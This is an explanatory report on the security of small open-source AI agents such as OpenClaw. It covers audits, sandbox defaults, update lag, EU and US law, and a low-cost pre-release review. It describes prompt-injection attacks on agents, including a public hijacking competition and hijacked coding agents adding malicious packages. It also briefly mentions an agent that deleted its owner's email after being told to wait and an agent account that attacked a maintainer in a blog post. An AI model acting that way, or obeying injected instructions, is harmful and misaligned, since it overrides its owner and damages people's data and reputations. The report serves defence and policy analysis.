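Steinberger used to publish every version alone. By the time he wrote his post, an employee of the foundation was working on releases with him, and every release went through scripted checks and a sign-off. Tests of complete agent tasks, which somebody used to have to run on a laptop, now run on each proposed change, and scanners look for weak code before maintainers merge it. The project added these pre-release reviews after outsiders had found faults in earlier versions, so they protect people who install OpenClaw now but came too late for those who installed it in January.

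According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, the fourth training session of its Secure Open Source Fund began in late April 2026. That was about three months after OpenClaw's surge. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a three-week course followed by a year of contact with GitHub's security staff. Each project receives $10,000, with $6,000 paid during the course and the rest at two later security check-ins. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote an incident response plan and audited the automated workflows in their repository.

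OpenAI sponsors OpenClaw, so the lessons were probably worth more to the project than the money. Josh Lehman told GitHub that agents can do nearly anything, "but you still have to know what to ask them to do", and that the course had taught him this. Matt Schlicht lacked that kind of knowledge when AI wrote Moltbook for him. Vincent Koc said that recent attacks through other people's code had also led the maintainers to examine the outside components OpenClaw relies on, remove some and get to know the people who maintain the rest.

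Checks on add-ons became stricter too. A test version of OpenClaw dated 31 March began blocking plugins by default if its scanner found dangerous code, though owners could override the block. According to ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), the marketplace has its own scanner, which reads a skill's files but doesn't run the skill. It can therefore miss harm that appears only when an agent uses the skill. It also flags harmless skills. Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 moderation cases in a month, and that about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

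### The Trail of Bits audit

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, a programme to find and fix faults in important open-source software. Engineers use OpenAI's models to search for faults, then check every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). They also write fixes, which maintainers can accept or reject.

OpenClaw's audit under this programme confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account. The maintainers put the fixes into version 2.0 and an older version they still support.

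The auditors found no critical faults, which is encouraging because maintainers had published 14 by the end of April. But two high-severity faults had either been missed in more than 1,300 earlier reports or arrived with newer code. Several problems resembled those that Suwansathit and colleagues had described in April. The software sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another, or failed to keep applying a restriction when an agent handled a request in several steps. The auditors also concluded that when an owner withdraws a permission, agents already running must lose it immediately.

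An audit covers the code that exists when the auditors look at it. According to OpenClaw, version 2.0 contained more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all the project had ever merged. If Trail of Bits worked mainly on the code from before these changes, nobody outside the project had examined much of what users received at the end of August.

The maintainers took longer over this release. After publishing 106 versions in 230 days, about one every two days, they published none for almost seven weeks. (Panto's count of 136 by early May probably includes test versions.) They used the extra time to check that the software worked for both new users and people upgrading, which tests reliability more than security.

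### Why the sandbox is still off

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), a page from 9 January, when the project was called Clawdbot, describes the sandbox as optional. The people who rushed to install the agent later that month could have switched it on if they knew about it. When version 2.0 came out, after eight months of reports and repairs, the technology site TechSpot reported that "sandboxing remains off by default", so new users still had to switch it on themselves.

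The maintainers explain that restrictions annoy users. They told GitHub that users had complained about tighter limits on the agent's working folder, while looser limits could lead to security incidents. Steinberger wrote that some of the hardening had taken features away from ordinary users, and that most of it dealt with threats to shared installations, which most users never face.

The later version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes restrictions that users would likely object to. The standard sandbox needs Docker, a separate program that runs software in isolated containers. Commands in the sandbox have no internet access and can't see the agent's usual working folder unless the owner changes the settings. With these restrictions, the website owner's assistant could not connect to her server or download a missing tool. She would notice this on the first day, but she would probably never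 notice a theft that the sandbox had prevented. Maintainers who rely on complaints to set the defaults will therefore hear much more about the problems a sandbox causes than about its benefits.

OpenClaw 2.0 tightened some defaults. It refuses a network installation that would leave the agent accessible without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. It also keeps the passwords it requests out of the conversation and away from the model. These changes barely inconvenience an honest owner, whereas a compulsory sandbox would interrupt ordinary work.

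OpenClaw's security programme page lists an approval prompt for unfamiliar commands among its defaults, but OpenClaw's trust model describes commands running on the host without a prompt as intentional. The programme page is undated, so one of these descriptions may be old. An owner who relied on the wrong one could be badly mistaken about what the agent will do without asking.

OpenClaw also offers a compromise that puts group chats in the sandbox but lets the owner's main conversation run directly on the computer. As a default, this would limit what strangers in a group could do through the agent, with little effect on someone who uses it alone. It would not help when the agent reads a malicious email in the main conversation. Owners who want stricter protection can choose NemoClaw, which makes the agent's home folder read-only and removes programming and network tools from the sandbox,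 according to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026). But the people who most need a safe default probably don't know enough to look for it.

### From the repair to the update

A fix can't bring back deleted email or make a stolen password secret again. Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub doesn't remove the malware from a computer that has already run it. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed one takeover flaw within 24 hours in February, but TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* urged owners to install the new version themselves. The confirmed attacks on Langflow came after its developers had published a fix.

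An example with invented figures shows how much slow updating matters. Suppose that 20,000 copies of an agent are running when someone reports a fault, and the maintainers publish a repair two days later. The delay adds 40,000 installation-days of exposure, where one installation-day is one vulnerable copy running for one day. Half the owners then update at once, and the number of remaining vulnerable copies halves every 30 days. Those copies add

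10,000 × 30 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 433,000

installation-days, more than ten times as many. If the maintainers had worked twice as fast, they would have saved only 20,000. The total also leaves out the time before anyone reported the fault, when an attacker might already have known about it.

Some owners have good reasons to delay updating. TechSpot describes complaints through July that OpenClaw's gateway would not start after an update. Version 2.0 stores conversations in a new format, and Help Net Security warns that owners who go back to an older release won't see any conversations started since the upgrade. Cautious owners can instead get the audit's fixes through the older version that maintainers still support.

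Software updates may also leave an owner's bad settings in place. In April, about 63% of the copies that a scan could reach required no login, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Популярний ШІ може розкрити паролі і листування*, a news report relaying an Ars Technica article. That figure excludes copies behind a home router, which are probably safer. The new installer won't set up an open agent, but this doesn't help somebody who set one up in January and never runs the installer again.

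No one seems to have published figures on how quickly owners of small agents install fixes, or counted how many developers have abandoned their agents or tool servers (programs that supply tools to agents). In BabyAGI's case, Nakajima archived the original script, and GitHub makes archived projects read-only, so people still using it have to find and fix its faults themselves.

### How AutoGPT keeps up

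AutoGPT's developers had investors and stayed with the project, although they changed its purpose. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the project had about 150 open pull requests in May 2026, many of them written by agents. Nicholas Tindle, its founding AI engineer, explained how the maintainers check this work.

The maintainers began with better guidelines and a wiki, but coding agents didn't read them, so they now keep instructions in the folders where the agents work. Tests must cover 80% of the backend code before a contributor submits a change. The submission form asks for a test plan, worded so that many agents start the program and try the change. Contributors also have to sign a legal agreement in a web browser. Agents are still bad at this, so a person usually has to get involved. If nobody signs within a week, the maintainers close the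 submission.

Tindle says that almost every submission now works, and that the usual problem is a change that doesn't fit the project's plans. He is describing his own project, though, and software that works can still be unsafe. Still, most of these checks take little of a maintainer's time, because the contributor's agent does the work. The maintainers also have a more thorough test, in which eight agents examine a change and run the whole program, but it is so expensive that they use it only for very small or very large changes.

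AutoGPT also took part in the Secure Open Source Fund. One lesson Tindle drew from it was to review which outside tools still had access to the project's GitHub account. Every tool the team had tried and dropped had kept its access.

### Projects that nobody audits

OpenClaw and AutoGPT were already famous when this help arrived. GitHub invited OpenClaw to join the Fund because it was the site's fastest-growing project. Trail of Bits asks applicants to Patch the Planet whether they maintain "something the world depends on". Favoring widely used software is a sensible way to ration expert time, since each repair protects more people, but it excludes most hobby projects.

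The Fund reached 71 projects in its first two sessions and 67 in its third, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026). GitHub classed 12 of the 50 projects in the fourth session as AI projects, and not all of those were agents. Researchers had found more than 1,500 public agent projects by the end of 2025, so the fourth session reached fewer than 1% of them.

Even the chosen projects struggle to keep up with what the auditors find. The running count in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 issues across 72 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 472 (23%), and another 207 fixes were awaiting a decision. The remaining 67% had no fix yet. Some of these issues may be minor or very new, but Trail of Bits says finding faults has become the easy part. Most of the effort now goes into confirming them, judging how serious they are and writing fixes that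 maintainers will accept.

Automated help could reach projects too small for a visiting engineer. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a scanner that sends vulnerability reports to open-source maintainers who ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Unlike in Patch the Planet, no person reviews these reports before they are sent. If obscure projects are eligible, the scanner could find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed for years. But a hobbyist whose agent has 200 stars would have to work out alone which reports were correct and then write the fixes.

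## Who else can check a small developer's agent, and what does the law require?

A hobbyist working alone still relies on other organisations. A model provider answers the agent's requests, a code host distributes the program, and an employer may own the computer that runs it. Any of them could refuse to deal with an unsafe agent, but each sees only part of what the agent does.

| Outsider | What it can see | What it can stop |
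|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every prompt, including the emails and command output that the harness sends back | Calls to its own models |
| Code host or package registry | Published code and its history | New downloads from its site |
| Skill marketplace | Uploaded skills | New installations of a skill |
| Employer or public body | Its own computers and network | Use at work |
| Regulator | Whatever developers report or hand over on request | Sale in its territory, if the law covers the product |

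The model provider sees the most because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. It could in principle notice an agent emptying a mailbox. But it can't see whether the owner has turned on a sandbox, and it sees nothing if the owner runs a local model.

### Model providers and the cost of agents

Anthropic's first known action against OpenClaw, in January 2026, was over a trademark. Its second, over money, came on 4 April, when it stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with outside agent software, starting with OpenClaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). They had to pay by use instead, and some faced bills up to 50 times higher. Steinberger, who by then worked for OpenAI, called this a betrayal of open-source developers.

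Anthropic had an ordinary business reason. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explains that a $20 subscription could run agents through OpenClaw that would have cost hundreds of dollars at normal API prices. The article describes a May plan to readmit outside agents with a fixed monthly credit that did not roll over. Anthropic then paused the plan. In a note dated 15 June, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that outside apps still drew on customers' subscription limits "for now". A note dated 7 October repeats this only for Anthropic's own developer tools, so it is less clear whether an agent like OpenClaw still draws on those limits.

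Google acted earlier and more abruptly. In February it restricted people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding platform, and some of them claimed to have lost their Google accounts. Google said they had used so much of its Gemini model through outside software that the service slowed down for everyone else, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*. One customer, Wilson0910, wrote in *Antigravity service disabled* that he paid $249.99 a month and had not known that the connection broke any rule. But a user in another forum thread, *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity for Open Source CLI Users*, quotes terms that forbid using Antigravity with "products not provided by us".

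PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Google readmitted everyone on 27 February but kept the rule. Google's updated help page lists OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as forbidden with an Antigravity login. Google also told users of outside tools to connect with an API key. Claude Code had more public safety information than any other agent in the 2025 AI Agent Index, so Google evidently did not base the rule on how safe each tool was.

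Both companies therefore let OpenClaw's owners keep using the same models with the same risky settings at a higher price. The restrictions may have reduced harm by making agents more expensive to run, but nobody had to fix anything to regain access. A provider could require safe default settings for access to its models. But it would have to detect which harness was sending each request, and an owner who objected could switch to a less strict provider, as Steinberger's friend did when Anthropic blocked him.

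### Code hosts and marketplaces

Code hosts and marketplaces have a better record of acting on safety. GitHub put the deepfake project behind a login page, and ClawHub scans skills and removes malicious ones. They can check a file before anyone downloads it, which a model provider cannot do, but they have little control over copies people already have.

European law mostly leaves this checking voluntary. Under the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which regulates the security of software and connected devices, hosting a program on an open repository does not by itself make the host a distributor. A distributor supplies products commercially and must check that each one carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules. It must also stop supplying any product it has reason to believe breaks those rules. A shop that sold agents would probably have these duties, but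 a site that hosts a hobbyist's free agent or a stranger's free skill normally would not.

### Employers and public bodies

Employers can keep an agent off their own machines without proving that it has a particular fault, though they have no power over its developer. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, quoting an article in Wired, reports that in January Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his technology startup to keep OpenClaw away from company hardware and work accounts because it was "unvetted and high-risk". It also reports that a Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their normal work laptops or risk losing their jobs. He was instructing only his own team, so this doesn't show that Meta banned the software across the company.

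Chinese authorities went much further. In March 2026, they warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees were not allowed to install it on personal phones that used the company's network.

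These details came from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). But Chinese officials have also expressed concern publicly. *AI bot hype in China* (heise online) reports that China's national computer emergency team posted its own warning on WeChat. *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a national vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

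The employers and the Chinese authorities all gave security as the reason for their bans. The bans protected offices and the data in them, but somebody who had queued in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed on a home computer got a warning at most. A developer also learns little from a ban unless the organisation explains what would persuade it to lift the ban.

### One developer under European law

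Suppose a programmer in Portugal writes an agent in her spare time and gives it away under the MIT licence. A year later she starts selling a version that runs on her own servers. Three European laws could apply to her: the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a security review before release. It covers software supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. The European Commission published guidance on it on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to rely on it. A summary by another law firm, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), helps to place the programmer's choices:

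| What she supplies | Her likely position |
|---|---|
| A free download, as an individual | Outside the Act |
| A free download from her company, which also sells a version | The company has the lighter duties of a "steward" for the free version |
| A paid agent that customers only reach over the internet | Usually outside the Act |
| A paid download | Manufacturer, with full duties |

In the first row, it makes no difference how many users she has. In January 2026, OpenClaw was a free program published by an individual, so the Act probably wouldn't have covered it even if every duty had already been in force. A free project doesn't become commercial because it releases often or because companies that use it contribute money or code. Volunteers who send in changes have no duties either, because responsibility rests with whoever controls the releases.

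Other kinds of income are harder to classify. The Act's introductory text treats donations above the project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but excludes donations accepted without an intention to make a profit. According to Orrick, the Commission thinks a donation link alone does not make a project commercial, even if it brings in more than the project costs. If people had to donate to unlock a feature, the donation would count as a price. A free agent can also count as commercial if it requires users to provide personal data for purposes such as advertising.

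Selling access to an agent on her servers would add few duties under this Act. The guidance, as Orrick explains, distinguishes software that a customer installs from a service that the customer only reaches remotely. A separate EU law on network security covers cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized and larger companies. She would still have to protect her customers' personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Nobody would have to approve the agent's permissions or test it with malicious emails before she sold access.

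But an agent is most useful when it can reach the customer's own files. If she sells a small program that connects a customer's laptop to her servers, the Act covers the program, and it covers her servers too if the program can't work without them. The free version could also count as commercial if she uses it mainly to earn money from another service. Under the guidance, an individual can offer a free version alongside a paid one, so whether hers counted as commercial would depend on how closely she tied it to her hosting business.

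### What a seller would have to do

Once she is a manufacturer, the Act requires her to assess the product's security risks before release, write the assessment down and keep it up to date. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and must be secure by default. It must also protect stored data, for example by encrypting it, and limit the ways an attacker can get in. Security updates must be free and, where suitable, install automatically unless the user opts out.

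Several of OpenClaw's early weaknesses would have been hard to defend under these rules. It kept passwords and keys in readable files, and it let web pages try gateway passwords without limit. Automatic updates would also shorten the long periods when owners run versions with published faults. Whether "secure by default" would require a sandbox is less certain, because the Act ties its requirements to each product's risks and doesn't prescribe particular tools.

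A manufacturer would also have less freedom to decide what counts as a fault. OpenClaw's trust model excludes people who share an agent against the project's advice. The Act requires a manufacturer to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and to warn them about foreseeable misuse that could create serious risks. A manufacturer could easily foresee colleagues sharing one office agent. The Act also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems wide enough to include prompt injection, even where a project's policy is to close such reports.

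The definition fits unwanted behaviour much less well when there is no attacker. Nobody was exploiting a weakness when Summer Yue's agent deleted her email after she had told it to wait. A product could meet the Act's security requirements and still guess wrongly what its owner wanted, which was the agent's most consistent failure in Hu and colleagues' audit.

Manufacturers usually assess their own products. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for listed types of product, such as firewalls, and for some others if the manufacturer hasn't followed recognised standards. The list includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", so an agent built mainly to run a household might qualify. An agent that can switch on a lamp but is built mainly for other tasks probably would not, because the classification depends on a product's core function. Even a listed product can avoid outside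 assessment if its code is open and the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.

After the sale, a manufacturer must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must also test the product regularly, list its main software components and give users a contact for reporting faults. An update can count as a new product, and need a new assessment, if it raises the security risk or adds a purpose the manufacturer had not assessed. The Act's example is adding a new way to enter data. For a team that adds another chat app every few weeks, repeated assessments could be a heavier burden than the first one, although the team need not repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect.

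The Act allows developers to release unfinished software that doesn't meet its requirements, but only with a clear notice and only for as long as testing takes. A company therefore could not sell an agent for years by labelling it experimental, with a warning like the one on Auto-GPT's front page.

Free code comes under the Act indirectly when another company puts it in a product. That company must check the free component, report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. Steinberger complained that people who found faults in OpenClaw rarely sent fixes, and this rule would require companies that use it in their products to share the fixes they write. A company that sells a substantially changed copy also becomes a manufacturer, so the law would require more of somebody selling a "hardened" OpenClaw download than of the people who wrote most of it.

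### Reporting since September 2026

Part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on sale.

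The Act requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability. The researchers who showed in January and February how to take over OpenClaw reported no real attacks, so demonstrations like theirs would not by themselves trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. A manufacturer that keeps few records may also never learn of an attack on a customer's home computer. The reports should help authorities see more of the attacks on commercial agents, but they will not cover attacks on free agents released by individuals unless somebody reports those voluntarily.

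### Foundations as stewards

The Act places open-source stewards between hobbyists and manufacturers. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project going. It must have a documented security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well, and it must cooperate with the authorities. If it helps develop the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It doesn't have to assess the product before release, and it is not allowed to put a CE mark on it.

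The OpenClaw Foundation probably counts as a steward under the Act, since it pays a team to develop software that companies build into their own products. Its security policy, release checks and incident plan already cover some of what the Act requires of stewards. The Act exempts stewards from administrative fines, so an authority would have to rely largely on persuasion.

It isn't entirely clear when stewards must begin reporting. The European Union brought forward the article on manufacturers' reports to September 2026, but the article that extends those reports to stewards is not on the list of early provisions. Read literally, the law gives stewards until December 2027. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* also lists the status of stewards among an industry coalition's concerns that the final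 guidance did not resolve.

Only an organisation can be a steward. If the Portuguese programmer publishes a free agent under her own name, she has no duties under the Act, but she may acquire some if she forms a company or foundation to look after it. The law therefore slightly discourages her from forming one, even though it would give users somebody more stable to rely on.

### The AI Act

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are supplied for a high-risk use, fall under the bans in Article 5, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50.

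Her free agent is a general assistant, so the AI Act's high-risk rules would not normally apply. They would if she offered it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants. An employer who turned it into a recruitment tool could itself become the legal provider of a high-risk system. High-risk systems need risk management, records and human oversight, among other things. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

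Article 50 of the EU AI Act matters more for an ordinary agent. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In the popular story of the agent that negotiated the price of a car, the person at the dealership might not have known. The duty applies even if the system is released under a free licence, and the Act's original timetable set its start date as 2 August 2026.

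Once she charges for the hosted agent, she can't count on the open-source exemption for that service. This changes little unless the service has a high-risk purpose, because the Act has few other requirements for ordinary AI systems. Its separate rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that train them, not to a developer who only calls such a model through an API. The Act doesn't require the developer of a general personal assistant to test the model and harness together.

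### Who pays for the damage

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable even if the injured person can't prove carelessness. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect.

The directive does not cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the programmer's first version is probably exempt. It does cover software that customers use over the internet, which includes her hosted version. She could therefore sell an agent that needs no security assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act and still have to pay for the damage it causes.

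A victim's claim depends on the type of loss. The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. If a defect made the agent delete a customer's family photographs, the cost of recovering them could qualify. The website owner in the earlier examples could not claim under the directive for lost business records. Money that a thief took with a stolen password would probably count as purely financial loss, which the directive also leaves to other laws. A stranger can claim without having bought anything, but the directive does not cover the loss of a place on a gym's waiting list.

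The victim must still show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This could be difficult because a model may respond differently to the same email the next day. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer who keeps records of what the agent received and did would be better able to answer such a claim.

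### The United States

California and New York have new laws for companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar after amendments, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law applies to someone who writes a harness and rents the model, however many users the agent has, because that person doesn't train a model.

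California's law addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that emptied thousands of inboxes would fall far below that threshold.

Otherwise, mostly ordinary law applies. To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. A developer who ignored a clear report of a serious fault would have a weaker defence than one who didn't know about it. A clear warning against the setting that caused the harm might help the developer. Many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which would exclude much of what a bad agent can cost its owner.

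An owner who sued would have to overcome the MIT licence's disclaimer of all warranties and liability. Courts in many states won't enforce such terms against claims of gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). A licence also can't easily bind people who never accepted it. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent's account attacked in a blog post, had agreed to nothing, although he might have a better claim against the person running the agent than against the programmers who built it. In Europe, a seller can't use a contract to escape liability under the new directive. Even if a claim succeeds, a hobbyist may not be able to pay the damages.

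The federal government has begun work on standards for agents. In January 2026 CAISI, the government centre that works with OpenAI on agent security, asked the public for information on securing them, and the next month it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose standards are generally voluntary, so a developer could ignore the results without breaking the law. A lawyer might still use a well-known standard to argue that a careful developer would have done more. Large customers could also write such a standard into their contracts, which would affect small companies sooner than hobbyists.

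### Whether the exemptions make sense

Much of the cost of a legal assessment is the same however many people use the software. If complying cost a hypothetical €20,000, a project with 50 users would spend €400 per user, while one with 200,000 users would spend 10 cents. Few hobbyists would pay €20,000 to release free software. Some would stop publishing, and others might publish anonymously, leaving researchers with no one to report vulnerabilities to. Most agent projects stay small, so exempting small projects spares many developers a large cost and exposes relatively few users to harm.

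The same arithmetic makes it hard to justify exempting a free agent with hundreds of thousands of users. The EU rules depend mainly on whether a supplier is acting commercially, and the American laws depend on who trained a very large model. Neither test measures what an agent can do on its owner's computer or how many people have installed it. OpenClaw was most dangerous to newcomers in early 2026, when one unpaid person controlled its releases, but the foundation, staff and paying partners it gained later would bring it under more of the rules.

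A threshold based on users would fit the risk better but would be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably count the users of a free agent. Steinberger also had almost no warning. If a law had given him six months to comply after his 100,000th user, the deadline would have fallen in the second half of 2026, after the first takeover faults and malicious skills. A shorter deadline would have required a security assessment from him when he was already struggling to answer his messages.

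The law can more easily reach companies that profit from a free agent, because they have customers, income and a legal address. The Cyber Resilience Act requires these companies to check the free code in their products and help repair it. The Act is weakest on hosted agents from very small companies. Such an agent can hold the passwords to its paying customers' email, yet may need no security assessment before launch. Covering these services would cost less than regulating hobbyists, and would leave programmers free to give away their first versions.

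## What safety review could a small team afford?

Before a first release, one or two people could finish a useful review in roughly eight working days, with direct costs under $100. Such a review would have fitted easily into OpenClaw's two quiet months before the January surge.

### Deciding what the agent may do

The review starts with a trust model, a page stating whose instructions the agent follows and what protections the developer promises. OpenClaw's is public, and anyone can adapt it. A developer who writes one before release can still change the design to match it.

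Next, the developer lists everything the agent can reach. Li and colleagues' *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* can serve as a free worksheet, because it divides an agent's work into eight stages, from receiving a message to storing logs, and gives typical failures for each. For the website owner's assistant, the list would include her inbox, her saved email login, the server's command line and the agent's own notes. Beside each entry, the developer writes the worst thing a stranger's email or a simple misunderstanding could make the agent do with it.

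The developer then removes whatever the agent doesn't need. An assistant that only sorts mail doesn't need a tool that sends it. The developer can often narrow broad tools too. The standard file-search command on many computers can also run code on the files it finds, so *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving agents a search tool that only searches. *Securing Agentic AI* (Brauchler, 2026) argues that agents should never see API keys. The harness can hold the key and add it after the model requests a call.

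The fourth step is to switch on a sandbox and approval prompts by default. Docker Sandbox can wrap many agents, and one team built NemoClaw to wrap OpenClaw. Most users won't set up these protections themselves, and Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's security shouldn't depend on its users' expertise. Approval prompts work best if they are rare, so a small team could reserve them for sending, paying, publishing and deleting. But even an alert owner can miss a disguised action. For example, a hijacked coding agent might add a reference to a malicious package and leave the programmer to install it later.

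### Testing it

Automated checks take the least effort. GitHub's *6 security settings every GitHub maintainer should enable this week* describes free settings that take less than half an hour to switch on. They scan code for dangerous patterns, warn about components with known vulnerabilities and block passwords or keys before they reach the public repository. Blocking passwords and keys matters more for people who program with AI, because AI-assisted changes leak them at about twice the usual rate, according to figures from the security company GitGuardian that GitHub cites. Another setting requires someone to approve each change, which a person working alone can't arrange.

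None of those checks tests how the agent responds to a malicious email. A developer can test this with the free kit from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The kit contains the test environment but omits most of the attacks to prevent misuse. The 95 published attacks worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models, so a developer whose agent calls Claude or GPT could pass all 95 and learn very little. The researchers offer to run the full set on request, which would be a much better test.

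Pirch and colleagues installed each agent on a virtual machine, saved a clean copy and restored it before every attack, so that one test could not affect the next. They also monitored what the agent did to the machine. A developer needs to do this as well as read the agent's replies, because an attack in the competition usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. The developer should also give the agent the same task without the attack to check that it still does useful work. The developer can use the same setup to test for ordinary mistakes, for example by asking the agent to "clear some space" in a folder that also holds the only backup.

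One outsider should then try to misuse the agent, first as a stranger who can only send it messages and then as a dishonest owner. The second role is the only part of this review aimed directly at deliberate misuse. Two developers could each spend an afternoon testing the other's agent. Paying an outsider need not cost much either. The competition's $40,000 prize pool came to about $86 per participant, although the organisers did not divide it equally.

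### Releasing it gradually

A small team should let about 20 people use the agent before releasing it to everyone, which it can do by inviting them to a private GitHub repository. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will encounter it. The chance is only 2% for a problem that affects one user in a thousand, so a small release mostly reveals common problems, such as confusing installation instructions that lead owners to expose their agents to the internet.

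Finally, the developer needs a way to receive reports of faults and deliver fixes. Writing a SECURITY.md file takes ten minutes at most, according to GitHub, and turning on private reporting takes one checkbox. GitHub Security Lab's *Five easy steps to secure your open source project* explains that GitHub then creates a private copy of the code where maintainers can prepare a fix. When they publish the advisory, GitHub alerts projects that depend on the code. Someone who only runs the agent at home would not get that alert, so the agent should check for updates and notify its owner.

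GitHub's guide supplies the times for the settings and the SECURITY.md file. The other times in the table are rough estimates for a developer who already knows the code.

| Step | Tool or guide | Working time | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the trust model | OpenClaw's public version | Half a day | Security faults |
| List what the agent can reach | Li and colleagues' eight stages | Half a day | Security faults, unwanted behaviour |
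| Remove permissions | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' advice | 1 day | Prompt injection, unwanted behaviour |
| Switch on sandbox and approvals | Docker Sandbox | 1 day | Prompt injection, unwanted behaviour |
| Run code and dependency checks | GitHub's free settings | Half a day, including under 30 minutes of setup | Security faults |
| Test planted instructions | Dziemian and colleagues' kit | 2 days | Prompt injection |
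| Ask an outsider to attack it | The team's own trust model | Half a day | Deliberate misuse, security faults |
| Release to 20 people | A private GitHub repository | 1 day, spread over two weeks | Unwanted behaviour, bad settings |
| Prepare for reports and updates | GitHub's private reporting | 1 day | Security faults |

The main expense is model calls for the tests. If a test takes ten steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the harness sends 55,000 tokens in total, because it resends the conversation at every step. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 300 tests cost about $50, plus a little for the model's replies.

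### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the agent resists all 300 planted instructions. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

If an agent passes all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time.

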